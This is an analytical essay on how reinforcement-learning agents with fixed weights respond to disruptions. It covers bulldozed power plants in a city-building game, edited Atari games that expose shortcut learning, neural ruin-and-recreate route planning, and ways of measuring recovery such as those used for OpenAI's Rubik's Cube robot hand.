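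The attacks that Earle describes followed the agents' failures on enlarged maps, so the agents faced damage and a larger map at the same time. If an agent had failed to rebuild, nobody could have told which change caused the failure. To separate the two effects, a tester could bulldoze a plant on a map of the training size and, in another run, leave the larger map undamaged.

### Altering Amidar

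In Amidar, the player traces 88 line segments while avoiding five enemies. Witty and colleagues rewrote the game as a program called Intervenidar, in which they could set every character's position and each segment's status. Their agents were deep Q-networks, which estimate $\hat{q}$ for every action from the pixels on the screen and take the action with the highest estimate. The main agent trained for about 50 million actions, until its reward stopped rising.

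They produced off-policy states in three ways:

- *Human starts.* Four people played 30 games each. The agent took over from 75 of the longer recordings, at nine points between step 100 and step 900.
- *Agent swaps.* The agent took over a game that a differently trained agent had begun.
- *Random actions.* The agent played normally, took 10 or 20 random actions, and then resumed.

To create unreachable states, they edited the game before the first move. A normal game always starts with no segments filled and with the player and enemies in the same places, so each edit created an opening position that the agent could not have met in training. The last column below gives the reward of a benchmark agent trained with that edit, as a share of the baseline.

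| Edit before the first move | Benchmark agent |
|---|---|
| Add one vertical line segment | 94% |
| Shift one enemy 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |
| Fill one to four segments | 77% |
| Start the player somewhere else | 90% |

The original agent did worst when it started somewhere else or when some segments were already filled. A single filled segment reduced its performance by an order of magnitude. In these games it mostly stood still, and many episodes ended before it had crossed one segment. The benchmarks of 77 and 90 per cent show that the edited games were not too hard. The 14 per cent benchmark for removed enemies is strange, since fewer enemies should make the game easier. Training probably went badly in that condition, so its benchmark is of little use.

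The agent that stands still resembles the idle policy in the five-tile game, in that nothing in either game prevents a better move. The network's value estimates in Amidar were also wrong, though in undisturbed play the errors were small and the estimates were too high about as often as too low. In off-policy and unreachable states, the network always overestimated, and it overestimated most in the states where it earned least. Episodes were shorter and value errors larger after edits than after human starts, agent swaps or random actions.

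Witty and colleagues then compared the altered states with states from training, counting two states as close if they produced similar activity in the network's last layer. The further an altered state was from the training states, the less reward the agent earned, and the filled segments and new starting positions were furthest away. Changes that hardly matter to a person thus made a large difference inside the network. As they note, a network could also produce nearly identical activity for two states that call for different actions, so a short distance does not guarantee good play.

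The largest improvement came from a small change to training, which was to begin each episode with 50 random actions so that the agent learned from a wider range of positions. This agent scored almost twice as much as the original from human starts and from all the edited positions, and it did better in every condition. With shifted enemies it came close to the benchmark agent. Longer training of the usual kind raised the score in the normal game but slightly reduced performance in altered states. Smaller networks did somewhat better than the full-sized one.

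This evidence comes from one game and one family of algorithms, but it suggests how precise an alteration needs to be. A state taken from a human game differs from the agent's own states in many ways at once, so a failure there is hard to trace to a cause. A failure after an edit is easier to trace because the edit changes only one thing. Bulldozing a single power plant has the same advantage, since the rest of the map is still the agent's own work.

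### Why an easier game is a fairer test

When an agent does badly in an altered game, the game may have become harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by making games easier, or at least no harder for people. If an agent can cross a busy road but not an empty one, difficulty can't be the reason, so they infer that the agent was relying on a *shortcut*.

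A shortcut works in training when it relies on something correlated with what matters. In the Atari version of Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can estimate the ball's height by looking at the paddle. Such an agent plays well, and a map of the pixels that influence its choices highlights the ball and both paddles, just as it would for an agent that followed the ball. Only a change to the game can show whether the agent relies on the ball or the opponent's paddle.

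Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) made such a change in *HackAtari*. The source code of the Atari games is not public, so they overwrote values in the game's memory while it ran. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two places, but changing only one of them moves the paddle, because the game restores the other at the next step. They used the value that moves the paddle to freeze the opponent after each of its returns, until the agent had hit the ball back. The ball remained fully visible, so the change would not have hurt an agent that tracked it.

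The average score of an agent trained with PPO fell from 16.0 to −12.6, on a scale from −21 to 21, when the game was altered. A second agent, trained on the altered game with the same algorithm, reached 18.1, so the altered game was easy enough to learn. The first agent had learned a behavior that worked only while the opponent kept moving.

The 2025 study enlarged the collection to more than 224 variations of 33 games and tested agents trained with several algorithms on 17 of the games. For 15 games, it also compared the agents with people on one variation per game. The table gives typical scores before and after the edit for five of these 15 games.

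| Game and edit | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Pong: opponent pauses | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
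| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

IMPALA, an algorithm that collects experience from many copies of a game at once, held up best of the pixel-based methods. Its agents also had a more elaborate network than most of the others, so the algorithm may not deserve all the credit. Even so, Blüml and colleagues report that it lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games. They measure the loss after subtracting the score of an agent that acts at random:

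$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{edited}} - R_{\text{edited}}) - (M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}|}$$

Here $M$ is the agent's score and $R$ the random agent's score in the same version of the game. A change of −100 per cent means that the agent now scores the same as random play. The published scores do include ten games with falls of over 50 per cent, but one of them is Bowling, where IMPALA's raw score rose from 45 to 62. It counts as a fall because the random agent, which already scored higher, improved even more. The other nine are real falls in performance, most of them of more than 80 per cent.

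Some of the edits remove the agent's source of reward along with the difficulty. In Kangaroo, the player can score by punching monkeys or by climbing to a captive joey. An agent that has learned to score by punching loses that reward once the monkeys are gone. Blüml and colleagues regard this as a fault in what it learned, since the aim of the game is to rescue the joey. But the agent was trained to earn points, and punching earned them. In the 2024 experiments, an agent trained from scratch on the version without dangers also scored 0. That version was easier for people but apparently harder for the learning algorithm, because its early attempts earned no reward. Stopping the cars in Freeway is a clearer test, since the reward for crossing the road stays the same.

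Bulldozing a power plant makes the game slightly harder. In the five-tile game with four turns left, perfect play collects 21 from the intact city and 20 from the damaged one, so an agent that recovers deserves some credit. Failure doesn't necessarily mean the agent relied on a shortcut, but the added difficulty is a weak explanation when the best attainable score has barely changed. The opposite kind of test would make the game easier, for example by adding a free power plant or a ready-made road. Hashim's agent failed such a test when it built over its ready-made roads.

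The attack separates a map full of zones from a working power supply, which normally go together. A policy that had learned to stop building power plants once the map is full would play well in normal games but do nothing useful after the attack. But the attack does not expose every shortcut. Every training game begins on an empty map without power, so each agent has had plenty of practice at building a plant when there is none. A policy that builds a plant whenever there is no power would pass, even if it had learned nothing else about cities.

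### How people coped with the same edits

The human comparison includes 128 players, although Blüml and colleagues mention 134 in their results. According to the appendix, 160 people completed the study, and 128 remained after the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing, had technical trouble or had not finished every phase. The description of the experiment also gives 128.

Each person played a single game. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes with their scores recorded, and then played the edited version for 15 minutes. Scores on the edited version were sharply higher on 11 of the 15 games and noticeably higher on two more. They fell slightly on Bank Heist, where the edit adds police cars that chase the player, and more clearly on Ms. Pac-Man. Blüml and colleagues suggest tiredness as one reason for the larger fall. Another possible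 reason is that people memorised safe routes through the first maze, which would be a human shortcut. Every pixel-based agent in the study lost a larger share of its score on Ms. Pac-Man than people did.

People had advantages that the agents lacked. They always played the edited game last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, so some of their improvement may be ordinary learning. The sample instructions for Freeway even include the fact that all cars have stopped. People also kept learning during the edited game, while the agents' weights stayed fixed, so a person's score on the first attempt after the edit would be a closer comparison with the agents' scores.

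The measure also leaves out how well each side played. In Pong, people were losing badly before the edit and still losing after it, and the agents' scores of about −15 on the edited game are not far below the human average of −12. The agents' scores fell a long way because they started near the top. The comparison shows that most of these edits are no obstacle to a player who understands the aim of the game, but it is much weaker evidence about how people and agents rank in skill.

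Blüml and colleagues list further limits. Atari games are visually simple, and results on them may not apply to more realistic tasks. The edits have no common scale of difficulty, so it is hard to judge how serious a given drop in performance is. If the collection becomes popular, developers may tune their agents to its particular edits, and it would then stop measuring generality.

### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

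One possible remedy is to give the agent a list of the objects on the screen, with their types and positions, instead of the raw image. Blüml and colleagues tested several such object-centric agents on the same 15 edits. As expected, colour changes hardly affected them. When the player's boxer turned red, the pixel-based PPO agent's score fell from 99 to −1, while one object-centric agent scored 96 both before and after. SCoBots, whose policies are decision trees over objects, lost less than 30 per cent on nine of the 15 games. Gameplay changes still greatly reduced the scores of most object-centric agents. A list of objects removes shortcuts that depend on colour, but in Pong it still includes the opponent's paddle, which an agent can follow as easily as in the image.

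Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, trace part of the trouble to the way these agents receive positions. Most get coordinates measured from a corner of the screen, so a reward five pixels to the player's right looks different at every place where it can occur, and the agent must learn the same response again and again. They measured positions and speeds from the player instead. On HackAtari edits of ten games, this change alone made a large difference:

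| Agent | Loss with screen coordinates | Loss with player coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 30% | 4% |
| Simple feed-forward network | 62% | 7% |

A pixel-based PPO agent lost only 7 per cent in the same test. That figure is not comparable with the much larger falls in the 2025 study, because the two studies used different games, training lengths and formulas. The pixel-based agent lost 88 per cent in another test, in which the whole picture moved slightly. The two object-based agents lost 5 per cent or less in that test when they used player coordinates, because the shift left their input unchanged.

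The choice of reference point greatly affected performance. In a simple game of tag, the transformer made 22.4 catches per episode with positions measured from the player, but only 1.4 with positions measured from a fixed landmark. Derstroff and colleagues chose the reference point by hand for each game and assumed perfect detection of objects, so they built this part of the agents' generality into the input rather than having the agents discover it.

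Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), a group drawn largely from the same Darmstadt researchers, rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch in *JAXtari*. This lets them change things that memory edits could not reach, such as the position of the ladders in Kangaroo. They trained PPO agents on 15 of the unaltered games and tested them on altered versions. Performance fell for most combinations of game and edit, and again some of the edits made the game simpler. This makes it less likely that the earlier falls were a side effect of editing memory, though a replication by an unconnected group would be stronger evidence.

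They also warn that altering a game can change its goal or the best way to play it, and a lower score then has no clear meaning. They recommend reporting changes to appearance, rules, rewards and difficulty separately. By that standard, bulldozing a plant on a map of the training size is a clean test, because the rules, the reward and the look of the game stay the same.

Like the player-centred agents, Earle's network responds to a local pattern, such as a block of houses, in much the same way wherever it appears, except near the edges, because the network's filters are the same everywhere. This could help an agent carry local habits, such as putting a road beside a zone, from a small map to a large one. This alone would not produce a good response to a missing power plant, because removing the plant changes what is on the map, not just where things are.

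## Why a rebuilt city can be better than the one destroyed

Earle suggests that chaos on the map leads to better cities by bringing out a "scale-invariant side" of the policy, a part that works on a map of any size. This explanation holds only if the network learned building rules that don't depend on map size, something about the stalled city kept those rules from taking effect, and the damage removes that obstacle more often than chance would.

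Earle's agents probably had some rules of this kind. The fractal network runs several stacks of layers of different depths side by side, and Earle's training pushed each stack to learn the game by itself. When the layers did not share weights, the shallowest stack played the city game best and the deepest worst. The shallowest stack has a single 3 × 3 filter, so it must have relied mostly on rules about neighbouring tiles. A rule such as "put a road beside a zone" is as useful on a large map as on a small one. Balancing housing against jobs is harder with local rules because demand depends on the whole city, and Earle's agents failed at it on large maps. A scale-invariant part of the policy could therefore explain denser blocks more easily than it could explain a large city that becomes stable.

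Other explanations also fit Earle's short account. The attack may have given the agent another try, and the player may have stopped after a good one. The attack may have made the map more like those the agent saw in training. The city might have improved, or been due for an upswing, even without an attack. The player may also have known what to destroy.

### Another try

Suppose that a policy with fixed weights always settles into one of two layouts. It reaches layout A, with a population of 40, with probability 0.8, and layout B, with a population of 100, with probability 0.2. A player who sees A bulldozes the power plants, and the agent rebuilds with the same odds as before. A player who sees B leaves it alone. If the player is willing to attack up to $k$ times, the city ends in A only if all $k+1$ attempts ended there, so

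$$P(B) = 1 - 0.8^{\,k+1}, \qquad \text{expected population} = 100 - 60 \times 0.8^{\,k+1}$$

| Attacks allowed | Probability of B | Expected population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 52 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 69 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 75 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 95 |

Three attacks raise the average by almost half, although the agent has learned nothing. The whole gain comes from the player choosing when to stop. A player who attacked good and bad cities alike would get an average of 52 after every attack, and one who attacked only B would lower it towards 40.

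A single attack on A improves the city only one time in five here, whereas Earle calls improvement "likely". But if an agent can build many different cities, another try will usually beat a bad one. A new attempt is better than a city at the tenth percentile 90 per cent of the time, and better than one picked at random from the worst quarter 87.5 per cent of the time. This is regression to the mean. Earle's players attacked cities that were doing badly, so another try would often produce a better one.

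The odds of reaching B after an attack don't have to be the same as the odds from an empty map. If an attack on A leads to B with probability $q$, then

$$P(B) = 1 - 0.8\,(1-q)^k$$

With $q$ = 0.2, this is the same formula as before. With $q$ = 0.5, the expected population after three attacks is 94, but this requires the damaged city to be a better starting point than an empty map. Earle's reading holds only if $q$ is higher than the share of good cities the agent builds from scratch. Nobody has measured either number for Earle's agents.

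### Where the chance comes from

A rebuilt city can differ from the destroyed one only if something varies between attempts. An agent that samples its actions from a probability distribution will build a different city each time. But the agent in the one published picture of an attacked city always took its most probable action, so the variation had to come from elsewhere.

Micropolis uses random numbers of its own. The player adds variation by choosing which plant to replace, what to replace it with and when to click. The surviving buildings also matter, because they give the agent a different map from the one it started with. Even a small difference can change the agent's most probable action at some step, which changes the map for every later build. If somebody restored the same city with the same seed and bulldozed the same plant at the same moment, a deterministic agent would build the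 same city again.

Route-planning software can get variation from the same two sources. In *Large Neighborhood Search based on Neural Construction Heuristics*, Falkner, Thyssens and Schmidt-Thieme (2022) use a neural network to rebuild partly destroyed delivery plans. They note that the randomness can come from the destruction or from the policy.

### Ruin and recreate

Destroying part of a solution to improve it is an established optimisation method. Schrimpf, Schneider and colleagues named it in *Record breaking optimization results using the ruin and recreate principle* (2000). In a seminar talk, Vanden Berghe traces the idea to 1981 work on ripping up and rerouting interconnections.

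A patent by largely the same group, Dueck, Maehler and colleagues, in *Optimization with ruin recreate*, spells out the procedure for delivery routes:

1. Start with a complete plan.
2. Remove some of the customers from it.
3. Take the removed customers in random order and insert each one where it adds the least cost without breaking a constraint.
4. Keep the new plan or go back to the old one, according to a fixed rule, and repeat.

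The repair rule in the third step, called best insertion, is simple and stays the same in every round, but it can still produce a better plan the second time. For example, four parcels have to go to addresses on a straight road, 10 and 11 kilometres west of a depot and 10 and 11 kilometres east of it. A van holds two parcels, and under the rule a second van goes out only when the first is full.

Suppose the parcels come up in the order west 10, east 10, west 11, east 11. The first van gets the first two and drives 40 kilometres. The second van gets the others and drives 44, for a total of 84. Sending one van west and the other east would reduce the total to 44. Removing and reinserting one parcel doesn't help, because only the van it came from has room.

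Removing two parcels, east 10 and west 11, leaves the first van with a western parcel and the second with an eastern one. The same rule then puts east 10 into the eastbound van, where it adds no distance, and west 11 into the westbound van, where it adds two kilometres, for a total of 44 kilometres. Of the six possible pairs, two lead to this plan and the other four lead back to 84 kilometres. Removing any pair from the 44-kilometre plan does not make it worse, so somebody who removed random pairs and accepted every result would still reach it eventually.

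The rule made better choices because more of the plan was already in place. On the first attempt, it had to place an eastern parcel before there was an eastbound van. Similarly, a city-building agent on an empty map places its first zones and plants with no city around them. It may do better when it rebuilds around surviving zones. This would raise $q$ above the odds from an empty map, even if the policy had no special scale-invariant part.

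Dueck and colleagues saw something similar on a standard problem of finding a short tour through 442 points. They built each starting tour from nothing by best insertion, then repeatedly ruined and rebuilt it, accepting every result. When they removed randomly chosen points, the tours were still getting shorter on average at the end of the run, so rebuilding can help even if nobody picks out the good results. But when they made large cuts, by removing all the points in one area or a run of consecutive stops, the average stopped improving after about 1,000 rounds.

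On 56 well-known delivery problems with 100 customers each, the method beat a strong earlier one 31 times, matched it 24 times and did worse once. For these runs, Dueck and colleagues used a rule that rejected plans much worse than the current one. Each run took 40,000 rounds, far more than a human player bulldozing parts of a city could complete.

*Using Constraint Programming and Local Search Methods to Solve Vehicle Routing Problems* (Shaw, 1998) had already proposed a closely related method, large neighbourhood search. A plan's neighbourhood is the set of plans reachable in one step, and removing many customers at once makes this set large. According to Vanden Berghe's summary, Shaw removed customers that were related to one another. Shaw then repaired the plan with branch and bound, a systematic search that skips groups of options once it has shown that they can't beat the best plan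 found so far.

A simple repair rule can be enough to improve on what was destroyed, but a more skilful one gives better results. In *Neural Large Neighborhood Search for the Capacitated Vehicle Routing Problem*, Hottung and Tierney (2019) trained neural networks by reinforcement learning to repair damaged delivery plans. They ran the same search, which repeatedly damages and repairs a plan, with the networks and with a handcrafted repair rule on 17 groups of problems. With the networks, the average cost was 0.04 to 3.10 per cent above that of the best solver they tested, compared with 0.89 to 12.14 per cent with the handcrafted rule.

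The comparison between route planning and city-building has limits. If a route planner removes a single customer and puts it back using best insertion, the plan can't get worse, because the customer's old place is still free. A neural network has no such guarantee and may leave the site of a bulldozed plant empty forever. A route planner can also return to the old plan after a bad repair, but a player who hasn't saved the game can't restore the old city and can only attack again or stop.

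### A network that rebuilds its own routes

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) describe the closest learned counterpart to the attacks on Earle's cities in *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Heavy Decoder*. They trained a network on optimal tours of 100 stops, then used it with fixed weights on tours of 1,000 stops. The network builds a tour one stop at a time, always choosing the stop with the highest predicted probability. Its tours were on average 3.168 per cent longer than the shortest possible.

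A program then repeatedly cut a random stretch out of each tour, had the network rebuild it, and kept the result only if it was shorter. The excess length fell to 1.416 per cent after 50 rounds and to 0.719 per cent after 1,000. Computing time for 128 tours rose from 1.6 minutes to seven hours. Since the network's choices were deterministic, the variation came from which stretch was cut and the direction in which the network rebuilt it. *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) treats this procedure as a kind of large neighbourhood search.

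This network had practised rebuilding stretches in training, which Earle's agents had not done, at least not deliberately. Luo and colleagues also tried the procedure on an older network called POMO, which had learned to build tours by reinforcement learning on problems of up to 100 stops. The table shows how much longer its tours were than the best possible:

| Method | 100 stops | 1,000 stops |
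|---|---|---|
| POMO's ordinary tours | 0.134% | 40.6% |
| Sampling new tours | 0.080% | 82.0% |
| 100 rounds of partial rebuilding | 0.115% | 25.4% |
| 1,000 rounds of partial rebuilding | 0.075% | 16.3% |

Sampling draws each stop at random according to the network's probabilities, so each try produces a completely new tour. It improved results on tours of the size POMO had trained on but made them much worse on tours ten times as long. Partial rebuilding improved results on both, probably because sampling can make a bad choice at any of a thousand steps, while partial rebuilding redoes only a shorter stretch and keeps the rest of the tour.

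For a large problem, then, partial rebuilding can work much better than starting again. This counts against the simplest version of the "another try" explanation, in which an attack is no different from a new game. But the program rejected every rebuilt stretch that was longer, so the figures combine the benefit of rebuilding with the benefit of keeping only the successes. A player who stops attacking once the city looks good gets a similar benefit from selection.

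### A map more like those in training

In most of Earle's experiments, the city-building agents trained on an empty 16 × 16 patch, so they were used to building with no power or residents. A blackout brings back some of those conditions.

This could matter especially on a large map. A 32 × 32 city as dense as a 16 × 16 one has four times the population, so the channel that carries the total population may hold numbers the network never received in training. If those numbers make the network choose poorly, the agent may stall until the population collapses, then build sensibly again. Earle didn't test whether this happens.

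Earle's Game of Life experiment is the best evidence for an explanation of this type. At the usual starting density, a 16 × 16 board has about 51 living cells and a 64 × 64 board has about 819, but the agent adds only one cell per tick on either. Starting the large boards with fewer living cells was enough to let the agent carry out its usual strategy there, without any attack or change to its weights.

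The result also supports part of Earle's reading, since the agent did have a strategy that worked on a larger board. It fits less well with Earle's claim that chaos brought out the better behaviour in the city, because in the Game of Life the agent did better with less chaos. A blacked-out city may be less chaotic than a working one, because most of its population and traffic are gone.

If the agent built a poor city from an empty site on the larger map, returning to an empty site should mostly produce the same poor city again, especially if the policy is deterministic. The explanation therefore works only if the agent builds better when the city-wide numbers look like those of an early training game but the map already contains a lot of housing. In that case, an attack should help little on a 16 × 16 map, where the numbers were familiar all along. On a larger map, any change that lowered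 the population to a familiar level should help, even one that left the power plants standing.

### A city that was changing anyway

Populations on Earle's larger maps fluctuated violently. If a city swings between nearly empty and full, a player is most likely to think it needs help when it is nearly empty. If the player attacks at that point, the next rise in population will follow the attack whether or not the attack caused it.

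A slow drift could have the same effect. Suppose an undisturbed city in layout A has a 5 per cent chance each game year of changing into layout B, perhaps because the agent samples an unusual action. After ten years, about 40 per cent of such cities will have changed. Attacks and rebuilding take up game time, so a city that is attacked several times also has several more years to improve by itself.

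Earle writes that the agent stabilised the city "once again", which suggests that at least some cities had settled before the attack. An upswing is a weaker explanation for the improvement in those cities. However, the published example is a city that kept fluctuating, and Earle doesn't say how long the players watched a city before deciding that it had stopped improving. If untouched copies of the attacked cities improved as often over the same period, the attacks would have made no difference.

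### The player's choice of target

In the van example, only two of the six possible pairs led to the better plan, so somebody who understood the problem could fix it in one round. Dueck and colleagues found that the type of damage also matters on the 442-point tour. Removing random points leaves a good framework of the whole tour for the rule to build on. Removing a run of consecutive points leaves one long link, and the rule often inserts the points elsewhere, so the link mostly stays.

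*Learning Large Neighborhood Search for Vehicle Routing in Airport Ground Handling* (2023) describes a network that learns by imitation which parts of a plan to destroy. Only this choice is learned, and a standard solver does the repairs.

Earle's players may have contributed some skill in the same way. A person who knows SimCity could remove a plant blocking a better layout and leave the useful ones alone. The players also sometimes replaced plants with other structures, and a road beside some houses would raise the population directly. In the Power Puzzle and the Game of Life, a single wire or cell placed by the player often determined where the agent built next. If the gain depends on the player's judgement, it should disappear when somebody picks the plants at random.

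### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations could be true of the same attack. Each one still predicts something that the others do not, or at least not by themselves:

| Explanation | Observation that would support it over the others |
|---|---|
| Scale-invariant rules | Attacked cities end up better than those the agent builds from scratch, on maps of many sizes, even if the targets are random and the population stays above training levels |
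| Another try | When attacks fall on good and bad cities alike, the rebuilt cities are on average no better than those built from scratch |
| Building around survivors | The gain shrinks as the player clears more of the map |
| A more familiar map | The gain appears whenever the population falls to training levels, whatever the cause, and is absent on maps of the training size |
| Change that was coming anyway | Untouched copies improve as much in the same time |
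| The player's choice of target | Plants chosen by the player lead to a gain, and randomly chosen ones do not |

The population condition in the first row tests whether the agent relies on general rules or on familiar conditions. In a large city with several plants, a player could destroy one and still leave the population higher than it ever was in training. The agent should then do badly if it needs familiar numbers, but cope if its rules hold at any scale.

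Whichever explanation is right, a better city after an attack shows that the fixed weights could already produce the better behaviour, because every choice the agent made after the attack came from the same weights that had produced the poor city. The surviving buildings, the simulation and the player may all have contributed to the result, and the weights need not have contained anything like a plan for it. In the two-layout example, the agent already built B one time in five before anybody attacked its power plants.

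## How to measure recovery from a disruption

Earle judged by eye whether a city had improved after an attack. Finding out why cities improve requires figures that someone else could compute from the same run: how far the population fell, how long it took to recover, its final level, and how often it never recovered.

### Four measures on one population curve

Suppose a city had populations of 98, 102 and 100 in the three steps before a player bulldozed its power plant. The table gives invented figures for the next ten steps, both for this city and for an identical copy that nobody attacked.

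| Step after the attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked city | 60 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 70 | 105 | 95 | 110 | 120 | 120 |
| Untouched copy | 100 | 100 | 105 | 105 | 110 | 110 | 115 | 115 | 120 | 120 |

Let $P_t$ be the population of the attacked city at step $t$, $B$ its average population before the attack (here 100), and $H$ the number of steps the researcher watches afterwards (here ten). Let $N$ be the number of cities the researcher attacks, and $n$ the number of those that do not regain their earlier level within $H$ steps.

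| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the fall | $D = (B - \min_t P_t)\,/\,B$ | 0.90 |
| Time to regain the earlier level | $T$ = first $t$ at which $P_t$, $P_{t+1}$ and $P_{t+2}$ are all at least $B$ | 8 steps |
| Final level | $F = (P_{H-2} + P_{H-1} + P_H)\,/\,3B$ | 1.17 |
| Probability of failure | $p = n\,/\,N$ | Needs many runs |

The measured recovery time depends on how long the population must stay at its earlier level before the city counts as recovered. If one step were enough, this city would have recovered at step 6, even though its population fell below 100 again at step 7. A city that swings between abandoned and populous needs a much longer window, covering at least one full swing.

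One run gives no useful estimate of $p$, the probability that an attacked city fails to recover, and even 20 runs give only a rough one. If 5 out of 20 attacked cities fail to recover, the estimate is 25 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 11 to 47 per cent.

The final level is a ratio, so it doesn't show the level the agent started from. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar ratio for robot arms that have made a mistake. On one group of tasks, the average success rate fell from 15.0 to 6.7 per cent. The paper reports this as a degradation of 55 per cent, but the robots had seldom succeeded even before the mistake.

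A good final level can also hide a costly recovery. *Toward Models of Impact and Recovery of the US Western Grid* (2022), a study of earthquakes and power supply, divides the area under the performance curve by the area at the original level:

$$R = \frac{\int_0^{t_f} P(t)\,dt}{P_0 \cdot t_f}$$

Here $P_0$ is the level before the damage and $t_f$ is the end of the period. For the attacked city, the ten steps add up to 740 out of a possible 1,000, so $R$ = 0.74. The city ended 17 per cent larger but collected about a quarter less reward, excluding the zone-variety bonus. It would have to stay at 120 for another 13 steps to make up the loss. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) compares two systems that used language models to do simulated household chores. They succeeded almost equally often, 56.3 and 55.8 per cent of the time, but their recovery costs differed by a factor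 of 4.8.

All these figures compare the city with its own past. When a city is still changing, the untouched copy is a better baseline. The copy averaged 118 over the last three steps, so the attacked city finished about 1 per cent below it, despite gaining 17 per cent against its own past.

In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) compare a disrupted run with an undisturbed one in this way, using a reinforcement-learning agent that manages a simulated electricity grid. They count the steps from the disruption to the lowest reward, then the steps from there to the highest reward that follows, which is the restoration time. In one example the two periods last about 190 and 110 steps. In the invented city they would last three and six. Since there is always a highest reward after the low point, an agent gets a restoration time even if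 it never regains its old level.

Tjhay and colleagues also measure how closely the grid's state matches its state in the undisturbed run. This measure would not suit a city, because a better city with a new layout would count as a failed recovery. Their disruptions falsify the readings the agent receives but leave the grid alone, whereas bulldozing a plant changes the city itself.

### The Rubik's Cube hand

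*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) is a good model for a quantified test. The team, at the AI company OpenAI, trained the hand's policy entirely in simulation. Existing software worked out which moves would solve the puzzle. The policy had to carry them out with five fingers, by rotating the top face or flipping the cube to bring another face to the top.

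The simulated physics, such as gravity and the size of the cube, varied widely between training episodes. Unlike Earle's network, this one had a recurrent memory, a set of numbers that it updated at every step and carried forward to the next. The weights stayed fixed during a test, so anything the policy learned about a particular cube had to be in that memory.

Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand did nothing but flip the cube, up to 50 times. They introduced a disruption after the 10th flip and another after the 30th. There were three kinds, which they tested separately:

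- *Memory reset.* They wiped the memory and changed nothing else.
- *New dynamics.* They drew new values for the physics but kept the memory and the positions of hand and cube.
- *Broken joint.* They stopped a randomly chosen joint from moving.

For every flip, the researchers recorded the average time it took and the share of trials that failed. They also ran trials without disruption and trials with a joint broken from the start.

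Without a disruption, the hand's time per flip fell by about 1.6 seconds over the first few flips and settled at about 4 seconds. Failures were also most common early on. If the hand was learning about its surroundings, a disruption should leave some of that knowledge missing or wrong, so the flips should slow down and then speed up again.

A robot hand failed more often after a change in physics than after a memory reset, probably because it kept making movements that suited the old physics. After a joint broke, the probability of failure jumped and then gradually declined.

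Recovery from a broken joint was incomplete. Hands that lost a joint during a trial never quite caught up with hands that had lacked one from the start, which in turn never matched intact hands. A hand with a dead joint may be slower under any policy, which could explain the gap between damaged and intact hands but not why it mattered when the joint broke.

Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the memory may have settled by the tenth flip and become harder to change. Another possible explanation is that the hands damaged later had at least ten fewer flips to learn about the damage. Comparing the two groups at the same number of flips since the break would remove this difference. The second disruption could also have contributed if it left some hands with two broken joints.

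### Trials that drop out

Harder trials are more likely to end early, which can make a policy seem to improve when it hasn't. Suppose 50 simulated hands have easy cubes and always take 4 seconds per flip, while another 50 have difficult cubes and always take 8, for an average of 6 seconds. A disruption then makes 40 of the slower hands drop their cubes. The average over the remaining 60 hands falls to 4.7 seconds, although none of them has become faster.

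To avoid this survivor effect, Akkaya and colleagues averaged times only over trials that reached 50 flips, so every point on the curve comes from the same set of trials. Because these averages describe only conditions in which the hand could finish, the researchers reported the probability of failure separately.

*ADP* (2026), a study of walking humanoid robots, instead assigns a fixed penalty as the recovery time of any robot that falls over after a push. This keeps every trial in the average, but the result depends on the size of the penalty. For attacked cities, a researcher could report the median recovery time, which needs no penalty as long as more than half of the cities recover. Leaving out the cities that never recover would overstate the agent's performance most when the attack did the most harm.

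### Why the memory reset looked mild

After a reset, a hand's memory holds no information about its cube, just as at the start of a trial. But the slowdown after a reset was much smaller than the extra time taken by the first flip, and almost no hands failed.

The reason was that each trial began with the cube in a random position, but after ten flips the hand had moved it to a convenient one, and resetting the memory did not change that. Comparing the flip after a reset with the first flip of a trial therefore mixes the effect of memory with the effect of position. The fair comparison is with the eleventh flip of an undisturbed trial, when the cube is just as well placed and the memory is intact.

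Cities raise the same difficulty, because an attacked city keeps most of its zones and roads while a city started from an empty map has none.

### Reading physical properties from the memory

The changes in speed are indirect evidence that the hand learned about its surroundings. Akkaya and colleagues also examined the memory directly, by training a small separate network to predict from the numbers in it whether a physical property, such as the cube's size, was above or below its average. They then tested these predictions in simulations with new values.

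At the start of a trial, the predictions were hardly better than guessing. As the hand handled the cube, accuracy rose above 80 per cent for the cube's size but stayed between 50 and 60 per cent for its mass. Mass may matter less for this policy, which flips the cube slowly and deliberately. A related policy that tossed a plain block around held more information about the block's mass.

In a finer version of the test, the separate network had to predict which of eight equal ranges contained the cube's size. With no information about the size, the uncertainty is 3 bits. Within five seconds, the memory had supplied about 0.9 bits, slightly less than the 1 bit needed to halve the number of equally likely ranges. The first flip took five to six seconds, so the hand gained most of this information at about the time it began to speed up.

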